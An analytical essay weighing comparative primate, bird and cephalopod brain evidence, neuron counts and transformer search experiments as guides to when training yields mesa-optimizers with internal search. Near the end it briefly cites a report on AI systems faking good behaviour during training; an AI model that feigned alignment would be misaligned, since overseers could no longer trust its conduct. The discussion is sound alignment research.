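The estimated half-life for all primates was 263% of the tree's length, or about 190 million years, which is far longer than primates have existed. The data are compatible with anything from about 31 million years to infinity. In practice, the model therefore describes brains that have been slowly growing or shrinking for as long as a lineage has kept the same way of life.

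The half-life for monkeys of the Americas was quite different, at about 1.3 million years. Diet, mating system and body weight explained 98% of the variation in their brain size. But the sample had only 32 species, divided among six combinations of diet and mating system, and Powell and colleagues had warned that equations with many variables and few species can fit very well and then fail on new data. Grabowski and colleagues conclude that no single rule covers all primates.

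### Causes, constraints and the direction of the equation

Dunbar and Shultz regard diet mainly as an energy constraint on brain growth, so they think most studies favouring ecology are wrong to test diet and group living as rival causes. Powell and colleagues doubt this account because it seems to predict that brain size is linked more strongly to diet than to home range, and they found the reverse. But their test is weak, since fruit-eating and wide ranging are correlated. The negative effect of leaf-eating in Grabowski and colleagues' model fits the constraint account fairly well. It doesn't show that social life was the original pressure, because energy would also limit a brain that evolved for finding food.

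Dunbar and Shultz also object to using brain size as the outcome. A need for larger groups may have selected for larger brains in the past, but among living animals, brain size limits how large a group can stay together. They therefore want to use group size as the outcome, as Dunbar's 1992 study did.

Dunbar and Shultz reanalyzed DeCasien's data, once with brain size as the outcome and once with group size. With brain size as the outcome, fruit in the diet and group size were both significant predictors. DeCasien's team had found no effect of group size (p = 0.74), a result that Dunbar and Shultz could not reproduce, with or without correcting for how the species are related. With group size as the outcome, only brain size was significant. This shows that diet does not help predict group size once brain size is known, but it does not show whether diet affected the evolution of the brain.

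Their preferred method is path analysis, which links several regressions in a proposed causal order and compares how well different orders fit. In their analyses, group size is associated with the size of the neocortex, and fruit-eating with the size of the rest of the brain. Powell and colleagues reply that path analysis arranges correlations to suit a causal hypothesis and can't discover causes, and that errors in the data affect it as much as they affect any regression.

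Dunbar and Shultz think Wartel and colleagues got unstable results because different equations test different hypotheses. This is a good answer to researchers who swap the outcome variable, but it doesn't explain why conclusions changed when Wartel and colleagues kept the outcome and replaced the data, or when Powell and colleagues compared two records of the same species.

Dunbar and Shultz also cite studies of individual baboons, chimpanzees, wild horses and dolphins in which females with good social connections live longer or have more surviving offspring. They know of only one comparable study of foraging skill, which followed six female baboons. The social evidence is much broader, but it shows that companions are valuable, not that keeping them requires a larger brain.

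### Poor measures and hidden groups

Group size is an imperfect measure of social life, and Dunbar and Shultz think careless definitions have hidden its effect. Databases usually list orang-utans as solitary because observers mostly see them alone, but many field researchers have described communities of about 14 animals who know and tolerate one another. A group size of 14 matches the prediction from the orang-utan's neocortex, while a group size of 1 is far from it. The aye-aye, a nocturnal lemur that forages alone, also seems to live in neighbourhoods of up to eight. Gelada and hamadryas baboons live in harems of 5 to 15 within clans of 30 to 50 and bands of 100 to 150, so their recorded group size can differ tenfold depending on which level is counted.

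These corrections are reasonable where field observations support them. They are less convincing as evidence for the theory if researchers make them mainly for species that don't fit it. A fair test would apply one definition to every species before looking at brain size.

Dunbar and Shultz also argue that fitting a single line to all primates hides separate "grades", which are sets of species that follow parallel lines. Suppose three species have brain sizes of 10, 20 and 30 and live in groups of 20, 30 and 40. Three others have brain sizes of 40, 50 and 60 and live in groups of 10, 20 and 30. Within each set, larger brains go with larger groups, but the six species together show almost no relationship, an example of Simpson's paradox.

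Dunbar and Shultz identify four grades in the primate data. Fitting a separate line to each grade raises the share of variation in group size that brain size explains from about half to 92.5%. They conclude that an equation without grades underestimates the effect of group size and so exaggerates the effect of diet, which seems to have no grades. However, they found the grades by running a clustering algorithm on the same data. Dividing a broad cloud of points into narrow parallel strips tends to make each strip fit its own line well, so the improvement needs to be confirmed in species outside the sample.

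The grades also change the prediction for people. In 2021 Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind made new estimates that averaged 59 people from the neocortex and 52 from whole-brain and body size. Dunbar and Shultz responded with estimates from the ratio of the neocortex to the rest of the brain:

| How they fitted the line | Predicted human group size |
|---|---|
| All the primates together, ordinary regression | 82 |
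| All the primates together, allowing for measurement error in both variables | 139 |
| Only the grade that contains the apes | 152 |
| Only the apes | 140 |

They compare these with an average of about 154 in 24 samples of human social groups, which ranged from 72 to 250. Using the apes' line makes biological sense, since people are apes. But the line is very steep, with group size rising as the brain ratio to the power 5.11, so overestimating a species' ratio by 10% would raise its predicted group size by more than 60%. The close match to 154 is therefore weaker support than it seems, especially as Dunbar had proposed a figure of about 150 long before anyone identified the grades.

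### Carnivores, birds and animals that live alone

Species other than primates offer a partly independent test. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara (2021) applied the same methods to 83 primates and 85 carnivores. They measured social life by group size and by a four-step scale that runs from solitary animals to species that always live in groups. In primates, diet was most consistently linked to brain size, and there was some evidence of a link with social life. In carnivores, home range was the most notable predictor, and the results supported neither social measure.

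Chambers and colleagues also point to large-brained carnivores that aren't especially social. Bears, and the group that includes weasels, badgers and raccoons, increased their relative brain size about as much as the dog family did. If group living were the general cause of large brains in mammals, it should be common in these animals. They suggest the social explanation may fail in carnivores because so few are highly social, which also makes an effect hard to detect.

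In carnivores, brain size seems to have changed more slowly than body size, so a species whose body grew recently may look small-brained for that reason alone. Dunbar and Shultz say that brain size correlates with group size in monkeys and apes, dolphins, elephants, and the horse and camel families, but in few other groups of mammals.

In many other mammals and most birds, Dunbar and Shultz say, brain size is related to the kind of relationship animals form. Birds that pair for life, such as crows, parrots and birds of prey, have larger brains than birds that pair for one season, which have larger brains than species that mate promiscuously and live in anonymous flocks. Dunbar and Shultz argue that a lasting bond requires coordination and compromise, while an animal in a large flock may deal mostly with strangers.

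If brain size depends on how demanding a species' relationships are, that would explain why some birds and antelopes don't have larger brains when they live in larger groups. It also makes the social brain hypothesis harder to test, since large groups count as demanding in monkeys and pairs count as demanding in birds. The idea would be stronger if researchers could measure how demanding relationships are in the same way for both.

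Dunbar and Shultz list Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022) among those who doubt that the cross-species evidence allows any firm conclusion. Hooper and colleagues recommend studying how selection acts on individual animals and taking a less human-centred approach to the social brain hypothesis. Dunbar and Shultz agree about studying individuals but want to keep people and other primates in the comparison, because leaving them out would discard the best-studied cases.

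Predators complicate the division between ecological and social pressure. In the fossil record, the brains of hoofed mammals and carnivores grew in alternating steps, with the prey's brains pulling ahead and the predators' then catching up. This resembles the contest between hiders and seekers, although the animals belonged to different species and many of the prey lived in herds. Among living mammals, species with larger brains lose fewer animals to the same predators, whether or not they live in large groups.

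Researchers can sometimes tell from a family tree whether sociality or brain size increased first. In hoofed mammals and carnivores, lineages usually became more social before they evolved larger brains, although carnivore lineages occasionally evolved larger brains first. In primates, the two changes are too close together on the tree to tell which came first.

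## Brain size, neuron counts and parameter counts as measures of planning

Studies of diet and group living try to explain brain size, and they can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they measure the whole brain or the neocortex. Even if they agreed, their results would bear on internal search only if animals with larger brains plan more. Biologists have tested part of this assumption by giving many species the same tasks and by counting neurons instead of measuring brain size. The parallel question for neural networks is whether those with more parameters plan more, which is easier to study because developers often release one design in several sizes.

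### Self-control in 36 species

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a 2014 study in which MacLean and colleagues tested the self-control of 567 animals from 36 species with two tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched it being moved to another. It failed if it searched the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque tube for food. The researchers then used a transparent tube, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

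Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, ahead of relative brain size. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, while group size did not predict the scores.

Most comparisons of diet and group living control for body weight, so they try to explain relative brain size. According to *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, relative size estimates the tissue left over once the brain has met the body's needs for sensing and movement. Absolute size may reflect a change in organisation, because neurons end up further apart as a brain grows and larger brains can become more modular. If absolute size is the better guide to ability, much of the dispute over diet and group living concerns the wrong measure.

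Neither of MacLean's tests requires planning. In the cylinder task, the animal already knows the way around and only has to stop itself from reaching straight for food it can see. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, distinguish this skill, motor self-regulation, from self-control in the stricter sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. They consider self-control in this sense essential to planning. But even an animal that waits for the larger reward is choosing between two options the experimenter has set, and does not have to work out a sequence of actions.

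*The comparative science of “self-control”* praises the size of MacLean's dataset but argues that the conclusion gives no insight into how self-control evolved. A later reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, questions how general the pattern is. In the A-not-B task, which had three cups, monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than the one-third success rate expected from guessing. Larger brain size was associated with higher scores in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not in the other mammals (p = 0.71). The reanalysis included only three bird species and one rodent species, so it could easily have missed real ability in those groups.

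Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws did about as well on the cylinder task as great apes, whose brains are far larger. Among the birds, species with larger brains still did better, as Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains*. Absolute brain size therefore seems to track performance among birds but not between birds and apes. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* also reports strong results from a small songbird. Parrots will wait longer for a better reward than most species tested, which is one reason to question whether the cylinder task is a good test, as *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* does.

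### Counting neurons

The African elephant shows why neither absolute nor relative brain size is a satisfactory measure of planning. Its brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three to four times as much as a human brain. Researchers often correct for body size with the encephalization quotient, which divides a brain's weight by the weight expected for an animal of that size. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives a quotient of 7 to 8 for people, around 3 for whales and dolphins, and 1.3 for the African elephant, about the same as for a squirrel.

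The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed counting neurons instead, especially those in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. She and Roberto Lent developed a method that dissolves brain tissue into a uniform liquid, so that researchers can count cell nuclei in small samples. The counts showed that the relation between brain size and neuron number differs between groups of mammals, and that primates fit more neurons into the same volume. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises the resulting account, in which the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up and people stand out because they have the most neurons. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, twice as many as the cortex of a gorilla or an orangutan.

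Whales are a hard test for the hypothesis that the number of cortical neurons is the best predictor of cognitive ability. The pilot whale's cortex is about twice the size of the human cortex. One research group estimated from thin slices of tissue that it contains more than 37 billion neurons, while another extrapolated from dissolved brains of related hoofed mammals and predicted only about 3 billion. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* points out that the higher figures, if correct, would contradict the hypothesis. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends partly on which counting method is more accurate.

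Neuron counts help to explain the crows. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, according to work that Chappell discusses. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* uses a dataset of 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles, and reports that neurons become more thinly spread as brains get larger. Doubling a brain's weight therefore usually less than doubles its neurons.

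Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species and measured intelligence using more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating a new food or using a new feeding technique. They left out owls, because observers rarely see nocturnal birds feed. Among the remaining 99 species, those with more neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, innovated more. Neuron numbers in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition, predicted innovation less well. The analysis allowed for how the species are related, and the link held after a correction for body weight.

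The bird study also suggests that researchers need not choose between absolute and relative brain size. As species in the most innovative groups evolved larger bodies, they gained disproportionately many pallial neurons, so their brains became large in both absolute and relative terms. Emus and ostriches have large brains mainly because they have large bodies, and they innovate little. This is why *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that innovation in birds correlates with relative but not absolute brain size.

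The evidence is less consistent within species, where more neurons should also mean better performance. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* cites support from guppies bred for different brain sizes, a failure to find the effect in laboratory mice, and moderate but uneven results in people. It describes the case as ambiguous even for primates.

An innovation count is a closer measure of flexible problem-solving than the cylinder task, but a bird may discover a new food by accident and repeat what worked. These results support a link between neuron counts and flexible behaviour. They do not show whether birds with more neurons compare possible actions before choosing.

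### What a parameter count leaves out

A large brain requires extra food in every generation, so a lineage that keeps one has presumably benefited enough to make up for it. A developer chooses a model's parameter count before training, so the count isn't evidence that the model's size was worthwhile, and a count of a trillion may mostly reflect the developer's budget.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how many steps a network can take in sequence. A search needs these steps because it has to work out the result of one move before it considers the next. In a standard design, doubling the width of every layer (the number of values it passes on) roughly quadruples the parameters but adds no steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles both. A recurrent network can double its steps with no new parameters by running the same layers again.

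Some Sokoban agents solved more levels after waiting, which gave them extra computation steps. Larger networks also raised the scores of DeepMind's AdA, but the gain could come from more stored knowledge as easily as from more planning.

Hubinger and colleagues use "model capacity" to mean the range of algorithms that training could find in a given network, which depends on more than its size. For example, a table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, however large it is.

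### How capacity can encourage or discourage search

A larger network can implement more algorithms, so those algorithms are more likely to include a search procedure that training can reach. But limiting a network's size restricts how much it can memorise, which Hubinger and colleagues argue favours compact general procedures such as search.

Suppose a network has to learn 1,000 mazes, each with 1,000 left-or-right choices. Memorising every route takes a million bits. Suppose also that a general path-finding procedure takes 50,000 bits.

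| Room in the network (bits) | Can it store every route? | Can it hold the general procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | No | No |
| 200,000 | No | Yes |
| 10 million | Yes | Yes |

Only the middle network has to use the procedure to do well. The largest could either memorise the mazes or use the procedure, depending on which solution training finds first and how strongly training favours simple solutions. With 100,000 mazes, memorising would take 100 million bits, and the largest network would also have to use the procedure to do well. In this example, whether a network needs the procedure depends on its size relative to the variety of its training data, so a parameter count is hard to interpret without a description of that data.

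### Latent planning in larger language models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, measured how planning varies with size in five Qwen-3 language models, which have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Reading a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show planning, since a probe could predict the next terms of 0, 2, 4, 6 in a model that does no planning.

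One test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". To write "an", the model has to account for a word it has not yet written. The two smallest models always chose the more common "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the 14-billion model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In a similar test on counting, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but did not use that answer early enough, so they still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

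Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on the patterns that represented the planned word. Switching them off made successful models less likely to write "an". Multiplying their strength by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The mid-sized models therefore seem to contain part of the same mechanism, but it is often too weakly active to affect the output.

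Rhyming couplets were harder. The 14-billion model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, but it mostly retrieved the rhyming sound near the end of the line. When the researchers inserted a different rhyme at the start, the larger models switched to it about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it did not prepare for it any better. Anthropic's researchers found much more rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

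These models seem to plan in some cases and not others. Hanna and Ameisen think a model learns to plan in common, simple cases first, after it has used up easier ways to lower its loss. They also suggest that next-token training gives weak pressure to plan, because the training text continues with the correct word even after the model guesses wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes. If they are right, a model of the same size could plan more after reinforcement learning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines where in a network planning information sits and whether it moves as the model writes. Its results suggest that distinct planning sites depend on particular combinations of size and architecture, and that representing future words well is not enough to produce them.

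The "an accountant" test also involves something simpler than internal search. The model represents one likely word and chooses "a" or "an" to match it, with no sign that it compares that word with others.

### Small networks that search and large ones that fail

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find connections in graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. With a suitable mix of training examples, the networks learned to search. For every point in parallel, they computed the set of points reachable from it, and each layer enlarged these sets by combining those from earlier layers. If the distance covered doubles at each layer, four layers cover 16 links and eight layers cover 256. Theoretical work cited in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs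 but Not Others* (2025) likewise finds that the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the graph's size.

Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found something similar in much bigger models. Their graphs were star-shaped, with several branches of equal length running out from a central point. Given a target at the end of one branch, the model had to name the first point on the path to it from the centre, without writing any intermediate steps. Nothing near the centre indicated which branch was correct, so the model had to trace the whole branch. They trained each model on one branch length at a time and counted a length as solved if the model did reliably better than guessing.

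| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Longest branch solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 1.6 million | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | Further training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 32 billion | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Not public | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not public | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Qwen 3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but could handle branches only two steps longer. More parameters helped much more with the number of branches. The small transformer couldn't solve graphs with ten branches of length three, which Qwen 2.5-7B solved perfectly. But none of the models trained on a graph with two branches of length six, only 13 points in all, could solve it. GPT-5.4 may be better than its figure suggests, since the researchers couldn't train it further.

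Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help either, which seems to contradict the argument that depth matters. The network probably had enough steps, but training never found the procedure. Models trained on branches of length five could handle lengths of up to eight, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than chance. Saparov and colleagues, who mixed short problems with long ones in training, had got small networks to look at least 15 steps ahead. These results fit well with Hubinger and colleagues' idea of reachability, because a model trained on easy problems is rewarded for each partial version of the procedure, while a model trained only on long branches gets no reward until the whole procedure works.

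The star graphs test looking ahead more than choosing between options. The small transformer's attention suggests that it started from the target and followed the links back towards the centre. A star has only one path back, so a network can do this without comparing options. The procedure that Saparov and colleagues found, which expands many sets of points at once, is closer to a search.

When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the target, the models solved branches of length 20 after only 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues had found that their networks still struggled with larger graphs even when they wrote out their steps, perhaps because exploring a tangled graph is harder than retracing a single branch. On tasks where written steps do help, the amount of text a model may write before answering could limit its planning more than its parameter count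 does.

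## Whether the brain evidence predicts where learned optimizers arise

A developer might read that monkeys in larger groups have larger brains and infer that self-play will produce mesa-optimizers more readily than generated mazes will. That inference takes five steps, each of which depends on a different assumption.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Species with more demanding social lives have larger brains | A correlation that survives a change of data or species |
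| Social life selected for those larger brains | Causation that runs from social life to the brain |
| Animals with larger brains plan more | A measure of planning that rises with brain size |
| An animal that plans is doing the internal search that makes a network a mesa-optimizer | Evidence about the mechanism as well as the behaviour |
| Other agents in training push gradient descent towards search, as group life pushed natural selection | Similar results from two very different processes |

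The prediction follows only if all five steps hold. If foraging replaces social life in the argument, the same steps lead to the opposite prediction, that generated environments matter more.

### How each step could fail

The correlation changes with the record of primate behaviour researchers use and with the animals they study. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish, many of which live alone and die after breeding once. Species that live in shallow water or on the seafloor had larger brains, but the study found no relationship between brain size and measures of social life. Large brains can therefore evolve with little group life, though social pressure might still be the stronger influence in animals that live in groups.

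Even a stable correlation can mislead about causes, because living species show the outcome of past selection. Dunbar and Shultz give an example from a dispute about monogamy. Lukas and Huchard asked whether monogamy evolved as a defence against males who kill infants. They found less infanticide in monogamous species and concluded that infanticide had not been the cause. But an effective defence would produce the same pattern, and monogamous primates typically score high on an index of the infanticide risk that species face without a defence. The problem that selected for large brains could likewise be hard to see in species that have solved it.

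Inferring planning ability from brain size treats the brain as one organ with one ability. Powell and colleagues point out that parts of the brain can change in opposite directions. Species active by day have relatively large regions for vision and small ones for smell, so total size is a poor guide to which parts changed. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* also warns that skills do not necessarily occur together, so an animal that does well on one test may do badly on another.

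Dunbar and Shultz did find that self-control links brain size to group size. Species with larger brains did better on two tests of self-control, and species that did better lived in larger groups. The path from brain size through self-control to a fruit diet was not statistically significant. Self-control helps an animal stay with its group, for example when it has to stop feeding because the others want to rest, but that doesn't require the animal to compare possible futures.

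The final step is to extend the argument from natural selection to gradient descent, which sets a network's parameters directly and does not enlarge the network. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, lists further complications: selection acts on genomes that build brains, the brains then learn their values, and human culture accumulates alongside.

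### Planning behaviour without search

The claim that a planning animal is searching internally depends heavily on a few experiments with apes and birds in the crow family. In one, Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens to put a stone into an apparatus for a reward. Later, with the apparatus out of reach, each bird chose between the stone and several useless objects. Choosing the stone looks like planning, because the bird had to wait 15 minutes, or 17 hours in another version, before it could use it.

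Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated this study and a similar one with orangutans and bonobos. His simulated animals learned by association and never imagined a future. After an animal in situation S performs behaviour B and arrives in situation S′, two stored values change:

Δv(S→B) = α_v [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α_w [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here v is the learned value of doing B in S, w is the learned value of being in a situation, u is a situation's inborn value (high for food), and each α is a learning rate. Suppose training has given the apparatus a learned value of 8 and the learning rate is 0.1. If picking up the stone leads to the apparatus, one such experience raises the value of picking it up from 0 to 0.8, although no food arrives at that point. Picking up a useless object leads to nothing of value, so the value of picking it up stays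 low. After enough trials the animal reliably takes the stone.

The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies. Lind concluded that associative learning might account for the results entirely, but the simulations don't show that ravens learn this way. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird research, argues that association can't explain everything birds do. For example, chicks with no relevant experience will walk away from a desired object to get round a barrier. This is evidence against learning as the explanation, but the behavior could be an inborn response that doesn't involve search.

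Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, used a stricter sequence. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Boeckle and colleagues conclude that the crows planned for a specific future event, but acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether animals can do this.

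Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system is one. Activity in a rodent's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, is more direct evidence. It sometimes represents places where the animal is not, and some researchers interpret this as imagining a route. But rodents have small brains, so this finding does little to support the claim that larger brains plan more. In one respect, the evidence for search is better for the small Sokoban network than for ravens, because researchers changed the network's plan and saw its moves change.

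### How far the biology should move a belief

A short calculation shows how an uncertain chain weakens a conclusion. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Take someone who starts at even odds that social features of training favour internal search more than ecological features do. Suppose that the biology would double those odds, to two to one or about 67%, if every step in the chain held. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the biology carries over, and that otherwise it is irrelevant and the belief stays at 50%. The result is

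0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 50% = 55%

The biological evidence shifts the belief by five percentage points instead of seventeen. The 30% figure is not especially pessimistic, since five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of holding, would all hold only about 33% of the time.

| Belief if the biology carries over | Chance that it carries over | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 30% | 55% |
| 67% | 90% | 65% |
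| 91% (odds ten to one) | 30% | 62% |
| 100% | 30% | 65% |

If biological evidence has a 30% chance of carrying over to networks, even perfect evidence could not raise the belief above 65%. So another large regression on primate brains would help less than evidence that brains and networks respond to the same pressures.

The doubling probably overstates the support for social selection, since the results for carnivores and cephalopods favour ecology. Someone who thinks the brain data as a whole favour ecology by two to one would end at 45%. A broken chain may also make the biology misleading rather than irrelevant. If large brains mainly store more knowledge, social training might produce networks that store more responses but do no more search.

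### The best case for the biological evidence

Natural selection is a base optimizer that produced animals that search, whatever the regressions on brain size show. But people who reason from their own existence face a selection effect. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this effect for a related argument, that human evolution shows human-level AI to be feasible. Any species able to ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10^1000, so human ancestry alone can't show that it was easy.

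The best reply points to intelligent animals outside the human line, such as octopuses, crows and elephants, whose intelligence the selection effect doesn't guarantee. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom take independent origins like these as evidence that complex learning and tool use are not exceptionally hard to evolve. They add that similar behaviour can come from different algorithms, and that the common ancestor might have had some rare, hidden feature that made these abilities possible.

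The usual example for planning is crows and great apes. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals and people deal with time, describes their flexible future planning as convergent evolution in lineages that separated about 320 million years ago. The independence is only partial, because planning depends on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex in mammals and on the corresponding regions in birds, so both lineages may have built on parts inherited from a common ancestor. Cuttlefish are a clearer case of independent evolution, since they have no hippocampus, but the evidence there is for memory of particular past events, not planning.

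*Lessons from convergent evolution for AI alignment* argues that traits that evolved repeatedly can reveal selection pressures fundamental enough to apply to AI systems too. Sharks and dolphins, for example, evolved similar bodies because the physics of moving through water favours that shape. The essay also warns that every case of convergence depends on some prior condition, and that it is often hard to work out which conditions mattered. Invertebrates living in the same water did not evolve that body. Planning may have evolved repeatedly only in animals that learned throughout life and had to supply their brains with energy, and a neural network meets those conditions only loosely.

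The Sokoban agents, trained by gradient descent, learned to plan from reward alone. The brain is therefore less important as an existence proof than it was in 2012 or 2019. Neither example shows which conditions make search likely.

### Theories about mechanisms

A developer can check each stated assumption of a theory of why planning is useful against a training run, but a correlation between group size and brain size provides nothing to check.

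Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated prey crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator chased it. Some prey planned, simulating up to 5,000 future states, about six moves ahead, before each move and picking the best action. Others acted from habit, choosing a complete route that had worked before and following it to the end. Mugan and MacIver varied how far the prey could see and how many obstacles stood on the grid.

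On an open grid, habit did about as well as planning, because nearly all successful escapes followed the same few routes. Habit also did about as well in very dense clutter, where few routes existed. Planning had a large advantage at intermediate levels of clutter, where patches of cover alternated with open ground and the best route depended on what the predator did. On open grids, additional planning helped more when the prey could see further. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became much more valuable once vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see perhaps a hundred times as far as in water.

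This predicts that training in a half-open arena with a pursuer that reacts will reward search more than training in an empty arena or a crowded maze. It also suggests that more variety does not always favour search, because adding obstacles beyond a certain point reduced the benefit of planning.

The simulation is a limited guide to neural networks. It compared planning with an unusually weak alternative, because habitual prey replayed whole routes without adjusting them, whereas a trained network can react to the predator's position at every step. Mugan and MacIver also gave the planner an accurate map and an accurate model of the predator, so they measured how much search helps an animal that already has it. The simulation leaves out the resources needed to build search, which are f in the budget model.

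The theory behind the cephalopod study transfers less well. It assumes that a larger brain needs more energy and development time, that it holds more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge improves survival or reproduction. In simulations, animals learned mainly by themselves under most conditions and relied heavily on learning from others only in a narrow range. A network of fixed size doesn't need extra energy or development time to use more of its capacity, and the theory's model tracks how much an animal knows, which can increase without any search. So the theory may predict little about mesa-optimizers, even if it explains octopus brains well.

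### Three kinds of claim

The general claim is that variety favours search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates it for any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. The argument doesn't rely on brain size. Comparisons of living species add little, because home range and diet are rough proxies for variety, and brain size is a rough proxy for search. The separate evolution of planning in different lineages is somewhat better evidence, since it makes it less likely that search is a fluke of one lineage.

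The comparative claim is that social pressure favours search more than ecological pressure does, or the reverse. The brain data bear most directly on this claim, since biologists collected much of them to settle that dispute, but they favour neither side consistently enough to be of much use. Basava and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found better cognition in more social animals, both across and within species. This supports an effect of social life but doesn't show that it is larger than the effect of foraging. Studying crows and apes doesn't separate the two pressures either, because both groups face scattered food and complicated social lives, and *Time in mind* credits both pressures.

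Dunbar and Shultz argue that choosing between two grooming partners takes the same reasoning as choosing between two pieces of food. If they are right, either social or ecological pressure could have produced the same general ability, and knowing which pressure came first in monkeys would not show which training method produces more search.

The brain data do not bear on the quantitative claim about how much more search a given change in training, such as doubling the number of opponents, would produce. The regression slopes relate brain volume to group size or home range area, and there is no way to convert cubic centimetres of brain into bits of search, or hectares into task instances. The slopes also differ between kinds of animals, and the enormous uncertainty in the estimate of human group size shows how badly such equations can extrapolate even to another primate.

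## Experiments that vary one pressure at a time

Biologists have to work with the species that exist, in which selection pressures occur together. A primate in a larger group has more relationships to manage, but it also faces more competition for food, travels further to find it and has more companions to learn from. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) treats group size as a proxy for this whole set of demands. At a 2022 conference, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel suggested using simulated agents to separate them, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI provides new insights into social learning*. Researchers can't alter a monkey's group size and cognitive capacity independently, but in simulated agents they can change each of these, and the habitat, separately.

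Simulation can also show how a regression behaves when the true history is known. *The meaning of social complexity* (2025) describes simulated species that differ in group size (10 to 100), in the number of partners each animal has (4 to 64) and in how often each animal interacts (100 to 500 times). Excluding combinations in which an animal would have more partners than its group can supply leaves 200 species. The animals played a hawk-dove game, in which each of two rivals either fights for a resource or gives way, and their memory evolved. The researchers then regressed memory on one social measure at a time, as a biologist would, and repeated this with some species left out to see how much the results depended on the sample. Powell and colleagues also had to deal with results that depended on the sample when they studied real primates.

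### Selection for larger networks in social games

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let network size evolve in a purely social world. Their simulated individuals played one of two games over many rounds, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect.

| Outcome of a round | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
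| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| One defects | Defector 7, cooperator 1 | Defector 8, cooperator 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In the snowdrift game, defecting is better against a cooperator but cooperating is better against a defector, so some cooperation survives even without repeated rounds. In a snowdrift population of 50 where nobody plays against itself, cooperating and defecting earn the same when 23% cooperate.

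Each individual was a small neural network that took both players' payoffs from the previous round as input and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It had up to ten cognitive nodes, which did the computing, and up to ten context nodes, which gave it a memory. Each context node stored one cognitive node's last value and returned it in the next round. Mutations added and removed nodes, and a network without any nodes repeated its opening move. Fitness was the average payoff per round minus a penalty for the number of nodes. All 50 networks in a population played each other, and the researchers ran each game 10 times, for 50,000 generations each time.

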